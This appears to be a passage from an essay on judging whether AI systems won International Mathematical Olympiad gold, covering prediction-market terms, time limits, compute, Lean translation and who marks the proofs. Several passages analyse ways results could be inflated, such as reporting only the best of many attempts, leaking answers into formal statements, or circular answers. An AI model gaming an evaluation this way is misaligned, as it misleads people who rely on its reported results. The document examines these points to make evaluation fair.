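Markets also need written terms because most traders are strangers, who can't settle an ambiguous bet by talking about what they meant, as two friends could. If they read the terms differently, the price mixes their beliefs about AI with their guesses about how somebody will interpret a clause, and it stops being a useful forecast of either. For this reason, the trader pietrokc repeatedly considered betting on Manifold but decided against it. He thought the outcome would depend on whether "two random people" considered the evaluation fair. Another trader objected that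 Yudkowsky and Christiano were hardly random, but pietrokc replied that he didn't know much about either of them.

The problem is worse when more is at stake. Manifold briefly offered a sweepstakes version of this market, with prizes worth real money, and then closed it. When a trader asked why, the reply was that the criteria were "not really good enough for a sweepstakes market". Another commenter advised people not to read too much into markets on how somebody will settle a bet, unless they accept that the result will be "significantly based on vibes".

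Pietrokc preferred a rival market, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, which had much more explicit terms. The AI had to earn a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems in the same time as the students, without querying the internet or seeing the problems beforehand. It could use unlimited computing during that time and work in ordinary language or Lean. Reliable publications had to report the result by 20 August 2025.

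Traders still asked about details such as the time zone of the deadline (the contest site's) and whether a combination of several models counted as one AI (it did). One trader noticed that the terms didn't require the system to be finished before the exam, so its developers could look at the problems and make small tweaks that happened to help. The market's author agreed that this was possible, but answered that nobody outside the company could verify compliance with a stricter rule unless the model was public. He also wanted the market to resolve Yes on an announcement like Google DeepMind's from 2024 if the system met the time limit and reached gold. He thought his terms balanced the risks of rewarding a cheat and rejecting a real success about as well as possible.

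Forecasting questions have set very different conditions for what counts as gold. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) required the AI to be open-source, a condition Yudkowsky thought foolish. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required only that some people unaffiliated with the lab could run the model, and it resolved No. Manifold's *What years will AI win IMO bronze (or higher)?* would defer to a neutral party if one judged the AI, and otherwise to the market's author. These questions covered different events, so none of them was wrong about what gold means.

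Explicit terms can also cause problems. Kalshi's real-money contract, *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, relied on the IMO Grand Challenge Committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm behind the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) prize, to determine its outcome. Polymarket's contract, which the data site Struct reproduces, named the Grand Challenge and the AIMO prize as its sources. But the Grand Challenge was inactive, and the AIMO prize was a separate competition with its own rules. Traders therefore had to forecast whether these bodies would declare a winner, as well as whether an AI would score gold.

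### Different views for different purposes

Christiano's comment on Manifold before the 2025 exam combined all three views. He held to his forecast's terms on the time limit and deadline but was much more relaxed about marking. He expected companies to do their own grading and would accept their conclusion if it looked defensible, writing that he was "not really looking to quibble with 6 points vs 7 points". A single point could decide the medal but mattered little for what he wanted to learn about AI.

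Christiano also had a rule about repeated attempts, which were one of Tao's concerns. A system could generate many proofs within the time limit and submit one of them, but a company could not make a hundred separate attempts of 4.5 hours each and report only the one that got gold. If a hundred companies each tried once with their own computers, however, a single success would be enough, because Christiano's forecast was about whether any AI would succeed. Someone comparing the companies' systems would still need to know about the other ninety-nine attempts.

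Mowshowitz made a similar distinction. He had competed in mathematics and in the card game Magic: The Gathering. He said the details on Tao's list absolutely mattered for competitions, but he didn't think they changed the conclusion about AI very much.

### Five points of disagreement

The three views differ in practice on five points, one of which is time. A time limit that rules out mindless search may be enough to show capability, but a fair comparison with students or other models also requires knowing how much hardware ran during those hours. The rival market's terms limited the hours but not the hardware.

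If people translate a problem into Lean without making it easier, the proof shows the same ability, but the system still hasn't taken the students' exam. Some contracts explicitly allowed human translation, and others didn't mention it.

Views differ on whether correct proofs, which any competent reader can check, are enough for gold or whether someone independent of the company has to award the points. Christiano would accept a company's own marks, while *IMO 2025* favored an outside arbiter.

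The date of an announcement affects whether outsiders have had time to check the claim, whether the developers have had time to adjust the system, and whether a contract's deadline has passed, but not what the system can do.

People also disagreed about which contest and which version of a system should count. AdamK would have accepted a new model's gold on the previous year's exam if the model had never seen the problems, while Neyman would have required a system built before the exam it took.

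## Days of computing against the 4.5-hour limit

The students' limit of 4.5 hours a day first mattered in July 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points on that year's problems, one short of gold. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

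### What the extra days bought

AlphaGeometry 2 solved problem 4, the geometry problem, within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., *Nature*, 2025) reports that AlphaProof solved problems 1, 2 and 6, taking two to three days for each. Neither system solved problem 3 or problem 5, both in combinatorics.

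AlphaProof builds a Lean proof one step at a time. A neural network with 3 billion parameters reads what is known and what remains to be proved, suggests next steps, and estimates how long the rest of the proof will be. A search program tries these steps in Lean, discards the invalid ones, and concentrates on the most promising branches. Before the contest, AlphaProof had trained by trying to prove or disprove about 80 million Lean statements and learning from its successes.

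A longer search solves more problems, but for the hardest ones AlphaProof goes through more training. Google's language model Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions and possible intermediate results. For example, if the problem is about all real numbers, a variant might cover only whole numbers. Gemini then writes more variants based on the most promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof trains on the variants and the original problem together until what it has learned from the easier variants lets it prove the original.

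The developers had stopped AlphaProof's general training and fixed its settings before the contest, so it spent the two to three days learning about the particular problem it had been given. Students also try special cases and look for useful intermediate results, but they can get through only a few in a morning.

AlphaProof also had to find out what to prove, because problems 1, 2, 5 and 6 ask for an answer as well as a proof. Gemini generated 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. This eliminated 99% of the wrong answers for problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6. This step alone would take 83 hours if the 500 searches ran one at a time for the full ten minutes each.

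Hubert and colleagues measured the benefit of extra computing on older problems. They counted in TPU-days, where one TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day:

| Average computing per problem | Method | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Longer search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | Training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
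| 500 TPU-days | Training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Increasing the computing budget 360,000-fold, from the smallest to the largest, raised the share of IMO problems solved (geometry excluded) by 25 percentage points. The last tenfold increase added only about 4 points on the IMO problems, but more than 10 on the Putnam, a competition for American and Canadian undergraduates.

These budgets are averages over benchmarks. Hubert and colleagues gave no total for the 2024 contest, so the 500 TPU-days should not be taken as the compute needed for an olympiad solution. They did report the compute used for preparation. Translating the practice problems into Lean took about 100,000 TPU-days, and the main training took another 80,000, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days.

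### If the score had been gold

The missing point could conceivably have come from problem 5. Gemini's candidates included the right answer to every problem that asked for one, and markers can give up to one point for a correct answer without a proof. But the system would have had to pick that answer out of hundreds, and the answer might have earned nothing under the marking scheme. Christiano wouldn't have counted a gold won this way, because his forecast followed the IMO Grand Challenge in allowing no partial credit, so a cut-off of 29 would have required five complete solutions.

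Even if four complete solutions had been enough for gold in 2024, as in some earlier years, Christiano's forecast would not have come true, solely because AlphaProof took too long. The developers had built it before the contest, and he accepted both formal proofs and human translation into Lean, but it took two to three days per problem, far over the 4.5-hour limit.

The Manifold market on the wager might still have paid out, but traders would have had to wait for either Yudkowsky or Christiano to concede or claim victory, which was enough to settle it. Yudkowsky had spoken of technical capability without mentioning a time limit, so he could reasonably have said that a system that solved four new problems in a few days had it. Christiano could just as reasonably have answered that the Grand Challenge, which they had been discussing, had a time limit.

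Manifold's rival market covered only the 2025 problems. If it had covered 2024, it would have resolved No because of the time limit alone, since its terms gave an AI the same hours as the students. Metaculus's question about an open-source AI would have stayed open because Google DeepMind had not released AlphaProof's code. A contract that required only a gold-medal score, with press reports as its source, would probably have paid. Google DeepMind's headline called the actual result "silver-medal standard" despite the three days of computing, so the company would surely have claimed gold if the score had been high enough.

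Traders took the result seriously anyway. On the wager's page, Manifold marked a jump of 20 percentage points beside a comment about an article on the silver score that was published prematurely and has since been retracted. It marked another jump, of 30 points, beside a link to the official announcement that one trader had posted with the words "It's over". The announcement did not resolve the wager, so the traders were presumably betting that a better and faster system would be ready by the following summer.

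### Christiano's rule for the clock

In his comment before the 2025 exam, Christiano said a system had to run within 4.5 hours for each day's three problems. This is easy to check if a company reports the time for the whole day, but in 2024 Google DeepMind reported times only for the problems its systems solved. A total based on such times can be too low because it leaves out the hours spent on unsolved problems.

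Christiano's solution was to assume that a system divides its time equally among the day's problems until it solves one. He gave the example of a company that reports solving problem 4 in almost no time. That leaves 4.5 hours for problems 5 and 6, or

4.5 / 2 = 2.25 hours each.

Christiano would give full credit if the company also reports solving one of these after two hours of work, but none for that problem if it reports three hours. In the second case, he would assume that the system had split its time evenly, run out after 2.25 hours on each problem, and solved neither. The company could avoid this assumption if its system had an explicit algorithm for allocating time.

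The rule sounds harsh because a system that solved one problem in three hours could have succeeded by ignoring the other, but it would have had to know in advance which one to ignore. Students face the same difficulty, and choosing when to give up on a problem is part of the exam. On a day when no problem is solved quickly, each gets only 1.5 hours. Applying the rule to 2024 leaves only the 19-second geometry proof and lowers the score from 28 points to 7.

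If a company published no run time, Christiano also planned to ask its researchers. If they didn't answer and the design seemed to benefit from very large amounts of computing, he would assume that the system had taken more than 4.5 hours and that they were keeping quiet for that reason. He thought this rule might be needed, though he doubted the equal-split rule ever would be. The rule gives companies a good reason to state a time, but outsiders would still have to trust the figure, which the IMO did not validate.

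The rule puts no explicit cap on computing power. The developer's cluster had to exist before the contest, and the system could use all of it for 4.5 hours. If one approach needed 1% of the computers, the developer could run a hundred approaches at once. A company with a larger cluster could do more in the same time.

### Contest hours in 2025

OpenAI reported that its model had worked under the students' rules, in two sessions of 4.5 hours, without tools or internet access. In the announcement, quoted by the software developer and AI blogger Simon Willison, OpenAI's Alexander Wei credited the result partly to "test-time compute scaling", which means letting a model do more computing while it answers a question. Wei's colleague Noam Brown confirmed that the model did this but gave no technical details, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math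 problems*.

Writing for Google DeepMind, Luong and Lockhart (2025) also reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that their model had finished within the 4.5-hour limit. In a post that reused their headline, Willison quoted their description of "parallel thinking", in which the model explores and combines several possible solutions at once. He found the result much more impressive than the one from 2024, partly because a single model had met the time limit. Google DeepMind had also given this version of Gemini "more thinking time", as quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, but the company did not specify what it was comparing this with.

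Both companies therefore passed Christiano's test, according to their own accounts. Neither disclosed how many chips it had used or how many lines of reasoning it had run in parallel.

In *openai claiming gold medal results* (2025), a thread Andy Jiang started on the Lean community's forum, Junyan Xu took the announcements to mean that OpenAI had used both 4.5-hour sessions and Gemini only one. If so, Gemini produced its five proofs in half the time. But Google's wording doesn't establish this, because the contest allows 4.5 hours for each paper, and a company whose system worked on both papers could truthfully say it had kept to "the 4.5-hour limit". Xu also pointed out that the number of sessions doesn't show how much computing each company used, which matters more for comparing them.

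Later remarks from people close to OpenAI's project give a rough idea of how long its model worked on a problem. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the interviewer recalled that models had reasoned about mathematics for a tenth of a minute a year earlier. Lecture slides in Stanford CS224R's *RL for LLMs reasoning* (2026) say that OpenAI's o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes and "our IMO gold model" for hours. These are again elapsed times, so the model may have followed one line of reasoning or thousands at once.

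### Seed-Prover's three days

The Chinese company ByteDance entered the 2025 contest by official invitation and was far more open about its run times. Its system, Seed-Prover, wrote proofs in Lean, and a separate geometry program handled problem 2. ByteDance Seed (2025), the company's research group, gave these times and IMO-certified points:

| Problem | Time to a complete proof | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
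| 1 | Four additional days, after the deadline | 2 |
| 2 | 2 seconds | 7 |
| 3 | Three days | 7 |
| 4 | Three days | 7 |
| 5 | Within one day | 7 |
| 6 | Not solved | 0 |

Seed-Prover scored 30 points in total, which is silver level. A full 7 for problem 1 would have raised the total to 35, exactly the gold cut-off. Seed-Prover had found the correct construction for that problem in time but needed the extra four days to complete the proof.

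Luoxin Chen, Liankai Huang and colleagues described the system in *Seed-Prover* (2025). In the abstract, they report taking part in the contest and fully proving five of the six problems, which a hasty reader could mistake for a score of 35. They later separate the four problems solved by the deadline from the one finished afterwards.

Seed-Prover's running time depended on which of its three settings was used. In the light setting, which takes one or two hours, it writes a proof and repeatedly corrects it using Lean's error messages. The medium setting adds separate work on the hardest intermediate results and takes hours to days, according to ByteDance Seed. This setting was enough for problem 5. In the heavy setting, the system starts with about 5,000 conjectures about the problem and tries to prove or disprove each one. After days of this, it has several thousand proved facts and uses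 a few hundred of the most promising to try to solve the problem itself. Problems 1, 3 and 4 required this setting.

Like AlphaProof, Seed-Prover spent days of computing on statements related to a single problem. It kept the facts it proved and reused them, whereas AlphaProof retrained its network. Only Seed-Prover's light setting would reliably finish within the students' 4.5-hour limit.

The IMO committee had asked for AI submissions by 18 July, two days after the second paper, so it certified a score for a system that had run for three days. Official points in 2025 therefore did not prove that an AI had kept to the students' time limit. Under Christiano's rule, Seed-Prover would have scored 7 points for problem 2 and none for problems 3 and 4. Problem 5 would have counted only if the system had solved it within its 1.5-hour share, and "within one day" does not show whether it did. The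 certified 30 points would have fallen to 14 at most.

Formal provers soon became faster. In December, ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025) reported that the next version had proved the first five problems in 16.5 hours. That is still longer than the nine hours students get in total, and the problems had been public for months.

Computing time fell even more sharply on other problems. According to the technical report *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), the old medium setting used 18 days on an Nvidia H20 chip for each problem and solved 331 of 660 Putnam problems. The new prover on its own solved 359, and ByteDance Seed reported that it used about 0.4 chip-days per problem. If both figures refer to the same chip, computing time per problem fell 45-fold within five months.

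### Elapsed time or total computing

In a 4.5-hour session, a student working alone gets 4.5 hours of thinking, but a company with 10,000 machines can use 45,000 machine-hours, which is more than five years of work for one machine. Tao made the same point with a science-fiction version of the exam.

Parallel attempts are especially useful to a system that works in Lean. Suppose that it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving a problem in any one attempt. If it makes 5,000 independent attempts at once, the chance that at least one succeeds is

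1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

Lean identifies the successful attempt automatically, whereas a system that writes in prose has to pick it out for itself.

Some people dismissed the time limit in 2024 for this reason. If a search can run in parallel, three days on one cluster could become a few hours on a larger one, and the limit tests little except the size of the cluster. Fitting 500 TPU-days into 4.5 hours would take

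500 × 24 / 4.5 ≈ 2,667 chips,

fewer than the 4,000 in Hubert and colleagues' illustration of the main training run. By this reasoning, AlphaProof was slow only because nobody had bothered to give it more chips.

But the calculation assumes that the work divides perfectly, and much of it doesn't. AlphaProof has to learn from one set of variants before it can use what it has learned on the next. Seed-Prover proposes new conjectures from facts it has already proved. More chips can test more ideas at once, but they can't test an idea that depends on a result the system hasn't found yet. A time limit therefore restricts how long a chain of discoveries can be, even for a company with unlimited hardware. Google DeepMind had plenty of chips and still took days in 2024. Perhaps it couldn't have gone much faster, or perhaps it saw no need to hurry. A claim that it would have met the limit needs an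 actual run to support it.

A limit on total computing would offset the advantage of a larger cluster, but it would be hard to set and enforce. Companies use different chips, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't publish even a rough total for 2025. It's also unclear which computing should count. Hubert and colleagues found that AlphaProof needed much less search to reach the same success rate as it trained. The final version solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 search steps per problem, which earlier versions couldn't match with vastly more. A company could therefore meet a strict limit on contest computing by using more beforehand. Counting the training as well would be odd in a comparison with students, because nobody counts their years of practice against the 4.5 hours.

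Elapsed time seems the better limit for a bet. It was in the Grand Challenge's rules from the start, a company can state it without revealing its hardware, and it excluded the multi-day runs of 2024 and 2025 without much argument. But it is a poor basis for ranking the systems that met it, because OpenAI and Google could both have truthfully reported 35 points in contest time even if one company's model had used a hundred times as much computing as the other's.

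## Problems translated into Lean by people

AlphaProof and Seed-Prover took days over some problems and started from versions that people had translated into Lean. How much the translation helped depends mostly on whether it contained the answer, because many olympiad problems require contestants to find an answer before proving it correct.

### Why a prover needs a translation

A Lean prover can't start on a problem until somebody writes it in Lean. The translator has to settle details that readers of English take for granted, such as whether a "number" can be a fraction and what happens when a formula divides by zero.

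In 2024, AI systems could translate problems into Lean, but not reliably. Google DeepMind used machine translation for AlphaProof's practice problems. In *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024), a thread that Eric Wieser of the AlphaProof team started on the Lean community's forum, Jason Rute explained why mistakes in these translations did little harm. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, so even a mistranslated problem was useful practice. In the contest, a mistake would have meant solving the wrong problem, and Google DeepMind (2024) had people translate the problems by hand.

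A translator can help a prover by including the answer in the Lean statement or by choosing convenient definitions. The translator can also restate the problem to remove a difficulty, for instance by asking for only one direction of an "if and only if".

### The sunny lines

Problem 1 of the 2025 contest, as published by the IMO, is a good example. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to the *x*-axis, the *y*-axis or the line *x* + *y* = 0. For a given whole number *n* ≥ 3, *n* different lines must together cover every point (*a*, *b*) where *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers and *a* + *b* ≤ *n* + 1. Contestants must determine all possible values of *k*, the number of sunny lines among the *n*.

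For *n* = 3 there are six points, arranged in a triangle: (1,1), (1,2), (1,3), (2,1), (2,2) and (3,1). Three values of *k* are possible:

- ***k* = 0:** Use the vertical lines *x* = 1, *x* = 2 and *x* = 3.
- ***k* = 1:** Keep *x* = 1 and *x* = 2, which leaves only (3,1), and draw a sunny line through it.
- ***k* = 3:** Draw one line through (1,1) and (2,2), one through (1,2) and (3,1), and one through (1,3) and (2,1). All three are sunny.

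But *k* = 2 is impossible. The one line that isn't sunny would be parallel to a side of the triangle. If it doesn't lie along that side, it misses all three points there, and each sunny line can cover only one of them. If it does, three points remain, and no sunny line passes through two of them. Either way, the two sunny lines can cover at most two of the three remaining points.

Larger triangles reduce to this one. The boundary has 3*n* − 3 points, and a line that isn't a side passes through at most two of them. For *n* above 3, 3*n* − 3 is more than 2*n*, so at least one of the *n* lines must be a side, which is never sunny. Removing it leaves the same puzzle with *n* − 1 lines and the same *k*, and repeating this leads back to *n* = 3. Adding sides back extends the three constructions to any larger *n*, so the possible values of *k* are always 0, 1 and 3.

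### With and without the answer

Suppose that `Possible n k` is shorthand for "*n* suitable lines exist, and exactly *k* of them are sunny". A translator could write the problem like this:

```
theorem p1 (n : ℕ) (hn : 3 ≤ n) :
    {k | Possible n k} = {0, 1, 3} := sorry
```

The word `sorry` marks a blank for the solver to fill, in this case the proof. Lean users call this "easy mode", because the answer is already there. In "standard mode", which some call "hard mode", the answer is a blank as well:

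```
def answer (n : ℕ) (hn : 3 ≤ n) : Set ℕ := sorry

theorem p1 (n : ℕ) (hn : 3 ≤ n) :
    {k | Possible n k} = answer n hn := sorry
```

In easy mode, a system only has to prove a claim already known to be true, while in standard mode it must also work out what is true, as students must. Someone who starts the sunny-lines problem without the answer may waste time trying to make *k* = 2 work, or looking for constructions with more sunny lines as *n* grows. Knowing that the answer is {0, 1, 3} rules out both. It also shows that the answer doesn't depend on *n*, which strongly suggests reducing the problem to *n* = 3.

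Even the form of the blank can be a hint. If `answer` were a single set instead of a set for each *n*, the solver would know from the start that the answer is the same for every *n*. Myers and Zhu's *Imo2025P1* avoids this by letting the answer depend on *n*.

A leaked answer can therefore be worth much more than the single point that an answer without a proof might earn. It is worth less when wrong guesses are easy to refute. In 2024, AlphaProof's wrong guesses were easy to refute for Problem 1 but not for Problem 6.

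The issue was unusually important in 2025. *IMO 2025 problem statements* (Myers, 2025) points out that all five problems outside geometry asked for an answer. In the same forum thread, Andy Jiang thought that, on a generous reading of early tests, ordinary chatbots sometimes got every problem right except the sixth. He suggested feeding their guesses to a Lean prover. Companies could therefore get most of the answers automatically, and had little excuse for having a person write them in.

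Standard mode has a loophole. Problem 1 in 2024 asked for all real numbers with a certain property, and the answer was the even integers. In *The set of all even numbers* (2024), a thread started by a user called AaronHu, Mario Carneiro asked what would stop an AI from answering "the set of all numbers with that property". The proof would then be one word long, because any set equals itself. Wieser asked what stops a student from doing the same. Presumably, a marker would give that answer no points. Lean has no general test for whether an answer is genuine, so somebody still has to check it. Rute suggested using a language model as the judge.

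### Myers's rules for translators

Joseph Myers chaired the committee that chose the shortlist for the 2024 IMO, and he wrote Lean versions of all its non-geometry problems before the contest. Myers's *IMO Lean formalization conventions* sets out his own view of how to do this well. His main principle is that the Lean version should cover everything the students have to determine or prove, and should give away nothing they would have to find out. Several of his more detailed rules show how easily a translator can go wrong:

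- **Keep the original numbers.** Problem 5 in 2024 involved 2022 monsters on a board with 2023 columns and 2024 rows. Myers's own solution works with *N*, *N* + 1 and *N* + 2, but he would keep the real numbers in the problem. Replacing them would suggest to the solver that nothing special about 2024 matters.
- **Watch out for junk values.** Lean gives every formula a value, so dividing by zero gives 0, and so does 3 − 5 when the numbers are natural numbers. A careless translation can turn into a different problem. An AI working on Problem 6 from 2001 once ran into a faulty version of this kind in miniF2F, a widely used set of test problems.
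- **Define the problem's own terms separately.** "Sunny" should have its own definition, as it does in English. AlphaProof's translators in 2024 instead packed everything into a single theorem, which Myers criticised partly because a practical system needs to cope with separate definitions.
- **Remove the comments.** The published file for the sunny-lines problem leaves the answer blank, but a comment just above the theorem says that it is {0, 1, 3}. That's harmless in a catalogue of solved problems, but it would ruin a test.

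Myers also wanted people to agree on such rules before a contest. Students who read the same language normally get the same version of a problem, but if AI companies each write their own Lean version, they may favour their own systems, even unintentionally.

### Who found the answers in 2024

When Google DeepMind announced its silver-level score, the mathematician Heather Macbeth asked on the forum whether AlphaProof had worked in easy mode. Kevin Buzzard assured her that it hadn't, and said that otherwise he "would have been ripping the claim to shreds". Wieser confirmed that the Lean version of Problem 1 left the answer blank, with some technical safeguards on what AlphaProof could fill in.

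Google DeepMind gave the same account in its notes on the proofs, which are quoted in Myers's 2025 thread. It said that people wrote the statements, and the AI generated the answers and put them into Lean. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who assessed the proofs for the company, agreed, saying that nobody had told the program what to prove. His remarks are quoted in *AI achieves silver medal standard*, an online discussion of the result.

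Outsiders could check the translations of the problems AlphaProof solved because the company published those proofs in full. It didn't release its translations of Problems 3 and 5, but no points depended on them.

### Clerical work or part of the exam

Gowers thought the manual translation qualified the result, but that the program had done the essential mathematics. The IMO Grand Challenge went further and made translation part of its rules to prevent disputes about scoring. On this view, translators do clerical work, much like the team leaders who translate the paper for their students, and their work lets a computer check every step of the proof.

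Lean is also difficult to work in. *LEAP* (2026), which introduces a method for proving theorems in Lean with language models, reports a baseline test in which a model received a correct proof in prose and only had to turn it into Lean. With 128 attempts per problem, the model succeeded no more often with the proof than without it. Having to write in Lean may hurt a system more than having people translate the problem helps it.

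The opposing argument is that reading the problem is part of the exam. Tao's list of ways to make students look better included having the team leader rewrite the problems in a more convenient form. A student who overlooks the word "different" in the sunny-lines problem may spend an hour on the wrong question, whereas a Lean prover starts with every condition spelled out by someone who understood them.

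A computer check can also fall short of certainty, even when the translation is right. Harmonic, an American company that builds AI for mathematics, published Lean proofs for the 2025 contest that relied in places on `native_decide`. This command runs a calculation as ordinary compiled code and accepts the result without verifying it in Lean's small proof checker. Alex Meiburg, who worked on the proofs, started a forum thread, *Harmonic* (2025), in which Kim Morrison said she had reviewed these steps by hand and thought they were correct. Myers replied that a proof needing such a review is an informal solution, not a formally verified one. He was right in principle, but an error was unlikely in this case. One of the steps, for example, checked that the set {1, 2, 3} has at least three elements.

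Christiano proposed a practical test for translations in his July 2025 comment on Manifold. People could translate the problems in any reasonable way into any formal language, but giving the translation to a human contestant "should not provide any meaningful assistance over seeing the original statement". The translation had to stay close to the original wording and could not reframe the problem to make it easier. Translators also couldn't add details to make the statement formal, so if a problem asked for an answer, the AI had to produce it.

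A version of the sunny-lines problem that includes the answer, {0, 1, 3}, fails this test because the answer would help any student. A version that leaves the answer blank passes, even though it runs to dozens of lines of Lean and an expert had to write it. AlphaProof's translations seem to pass too.

The test is sensible for a bet about whether an AI can do what a gold medallist does. It's less useful for comparing provers, because the choice of definitions can save a computer a lot of work without helping a student.

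### Entries without a translator

The argument became much weaker in July 2025. OpenAI said, in remarks quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, that its model had read the official problem statements, and Google DeepMind's model also worked in ordinary language from start to finish. Neither company needed anyone to write the problems in Lean, so no translator could leak an answer. Both also scored higher than AlphaProof had. Their systems were quite different from AlphaProof, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that reading the problems had never been the main difficulty.

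On 16 July, the day of the second exam paper, Myers published Lean versions of the problems and wrote that companies reporting formal results without a common version would have "earned criticism for evading comparability". The IMO had also been ready to supply Lean versions, but ByteDance and Harmonic each used their own.

### ByteDance's translations

ByteDance Seed announced that people had formalized the statements by hand "to ensure accuracy". Zheng Yuan, replying on the project's behalf in *IMO 2025 P1* (2025), a forum thread started by Jakob von Raumer, confirmed this for the sunny-lines problem. For the geometry problem, *Seed-Prover* says the separate geometry program also started from a "human-provided problem formulation". ByteDance did not say in its announcement whether people or the AI had supplied the answers, so it's unclear whether its entry passes the second half of Christiano's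 test.

In the sunny-lines problem, ByteDance's translators treated vertical lines separately and described all the others as functions, in effect *y* = *mx* + *c*, which may have helped. Myers's version uses Lean's general definition of a line in the plane, so a solver first has to connect that definition to coordinates. Von Raumer mostly followed Myers's version when he wrote his own solution, and found that Lean's library had no convenient rule for checking whether a point lies on the line through two others. He thought ByteDance's choice might be the best.

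A student would gain nothing from this, because every contestant knows the equation of a line. It therefore passes Christiano's test, although it could give one prover an advantage over another that had to use Myers's version. Even with it, Seed-Prover finished its proof of this problem only after the deadline.

### Harmonic's separate answer system

Harmonic's system, Aristotle, proved every problem except Problem 6. When the company presented the results on 28 July, it showed a file that already contained an answer and said the AI had received that file. Myers asked in Meiburg's thread whether Aristotle had worked in easy mode.

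Harmonic's chief executive, Tudor Achim, replied that a separate system had proposed each answer, and that the prover had received only the final answer, in the Lean statement, without the reasoning behind it. He said the company had no more to share about how this worked. The prover had therefore been in easy mode, but on Harmonic's account its AI had still found the answers.

Emily Riehl then asked whether the separate system had written the complete Lean statements or had only proposed answers for people to put into them. She also asked how long each stage took. Nobody from Harmonic answered her in the thread. Copying an answer into a file would be clerical work, but if the system proposed several answers and somebody picked the right one, that person did part of the contestant's job, and the entry would fail Christiano's test.

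Bhavik Mehta noticed that some theorem statements differed between Harmonic's problem files and its solution files. At Myers's request, Achim posted the statement of Problem 6 with the answer still blank. This fits his account of a separate system filling in the blanks, but the published files don't show who filled them in for the other problems.

### Formal problems in 2026

People still wrote Lean statements by hand in 2026. *LEAP* tested provers on 60 olympiad-style problems that Lean experts had formalized and checked manually. Many other test sets include the answers. In *The formal-imo benchmark*, Google DeepMind's collection of past IMO problems in Lean, the translators write in the answer and label it to show which part a contestant would have had to find. Unless a tester removes the labelled answers, a prover that solves these problems has done less than a student who solved them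 in the exam.

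## Who marks the proofs: companies or official coordinators

The 2025 entries from OpenAI and Google DeepMind needed no translators, but they did need markers because they were written in prose. OpenAI chose its own markers, and Google DeepMind used IMO coordinators. Both companies reported 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold cut-off.

### The two procedures in 2025

When Alexander Wei announced OpenAI's result, he said that three former IMO medallists had marked each of the model's proofs independently, and that OpenAI finalised the scores once all three agreed. The model wrote proofs for the first five problems, and each got 7 points. It handed in nothing for problem 6, and Wei later said it "knew" it didn't have a correct solution. OpenAI published the proofs with the announcement, but Wei did not name the markers or say whether they had disagreed at first.

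Google DeepMind's model also produced five proofs in prose. The company gave them to the IMO, whose coordinators marked them. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the total of 35 points. In a post that Willison quoted, the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, described the results as "officially graded and certified by IMO coordinators and experts". He also called Google DeepMind part of an "inaugural cohort", which included ByteDance. Google DeepMind published its proofs too.

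| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Markers | Three former medallists chosen by the company | IMO coordinators |
| Access to the IMO's marking schemes | No | Yes, through the coordinators |
| Someone to argue for a higher mark, like a team leader | Nobody reported | Nobody reported |
| Who announced or confirmed the 35 points | OpenAI | The IMO's president |
| Who vouched for the time limit and the lack of human help | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
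| Proofs published | Yes | Yes |

Official coordinators first marked an AI's proofs in 2025. In 2024, Google DeepMind chose its own markers for its silver-level entry, as OpenAI did in 2025, and asked mathematicians including Timothy Gowers to assess it. They had less to decide than OpenAI's markers because Lean had already checked the proofs from DeepMind's AlphaProof.

### One point from silver

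How much the choice of markers matters depends on how likely they are to differ by a point. Suppose that each of the five proofs independently has a 2% chance of losing a point when somebody else marks it. The chance that all five keep their 7 points is

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90.

With a 5% chance per proof, it is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

A seemingly negligible risk on each proof therefore adds up to a 10% to 23% chance of silver. A 95% chance of gold would require a risk of about 1% per proof. These percentages are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often two panels disagree on AI proofs.

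The sum is also a little too pessimistic, because a strict panel will probably be strict about all five proofs. For example, suppose nine panels in ten would never deduct a point from proofs like these, while the tenth would deduct one from 30% of them. The average risk is 3% per proof, which would give a 0.86 chance of gold if the risks were independent. In fact the chance is

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.92.

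Neither company had points from problem 6 to offset a deduction elsewhere. A student who earned one point there for a useful observation could lose one on another problem and still get gold.

Many students were in the same position as the AI systems. A comment in ilreb's *Maxproof* (2026), an online discussion thread, quotes a blogger's count of 46 contestants who won gold in 2025 with exactly 35 points, almost two thirds of the 72 gold medallists. Unlike the AI systems, each of these students had a leader and deputy who could contest a deduction.

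The sunny-lines problem, described earlier, shows how two careful markers could give different scores. One step is to prove that *k* = 2 is impossible for the triangle of six points. Suppose a student considers the case where the one line that isn't sunny is *x* = 1, and writes that two sunny lines clearly can't cover the remaining three points. This is true because no sunny line passes through two of them, but the student hasn't given that reason. One marker might think the diagram makes it obvious and give 7, while another might see a gap in a crucial step and give 6.

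### The case against company marking

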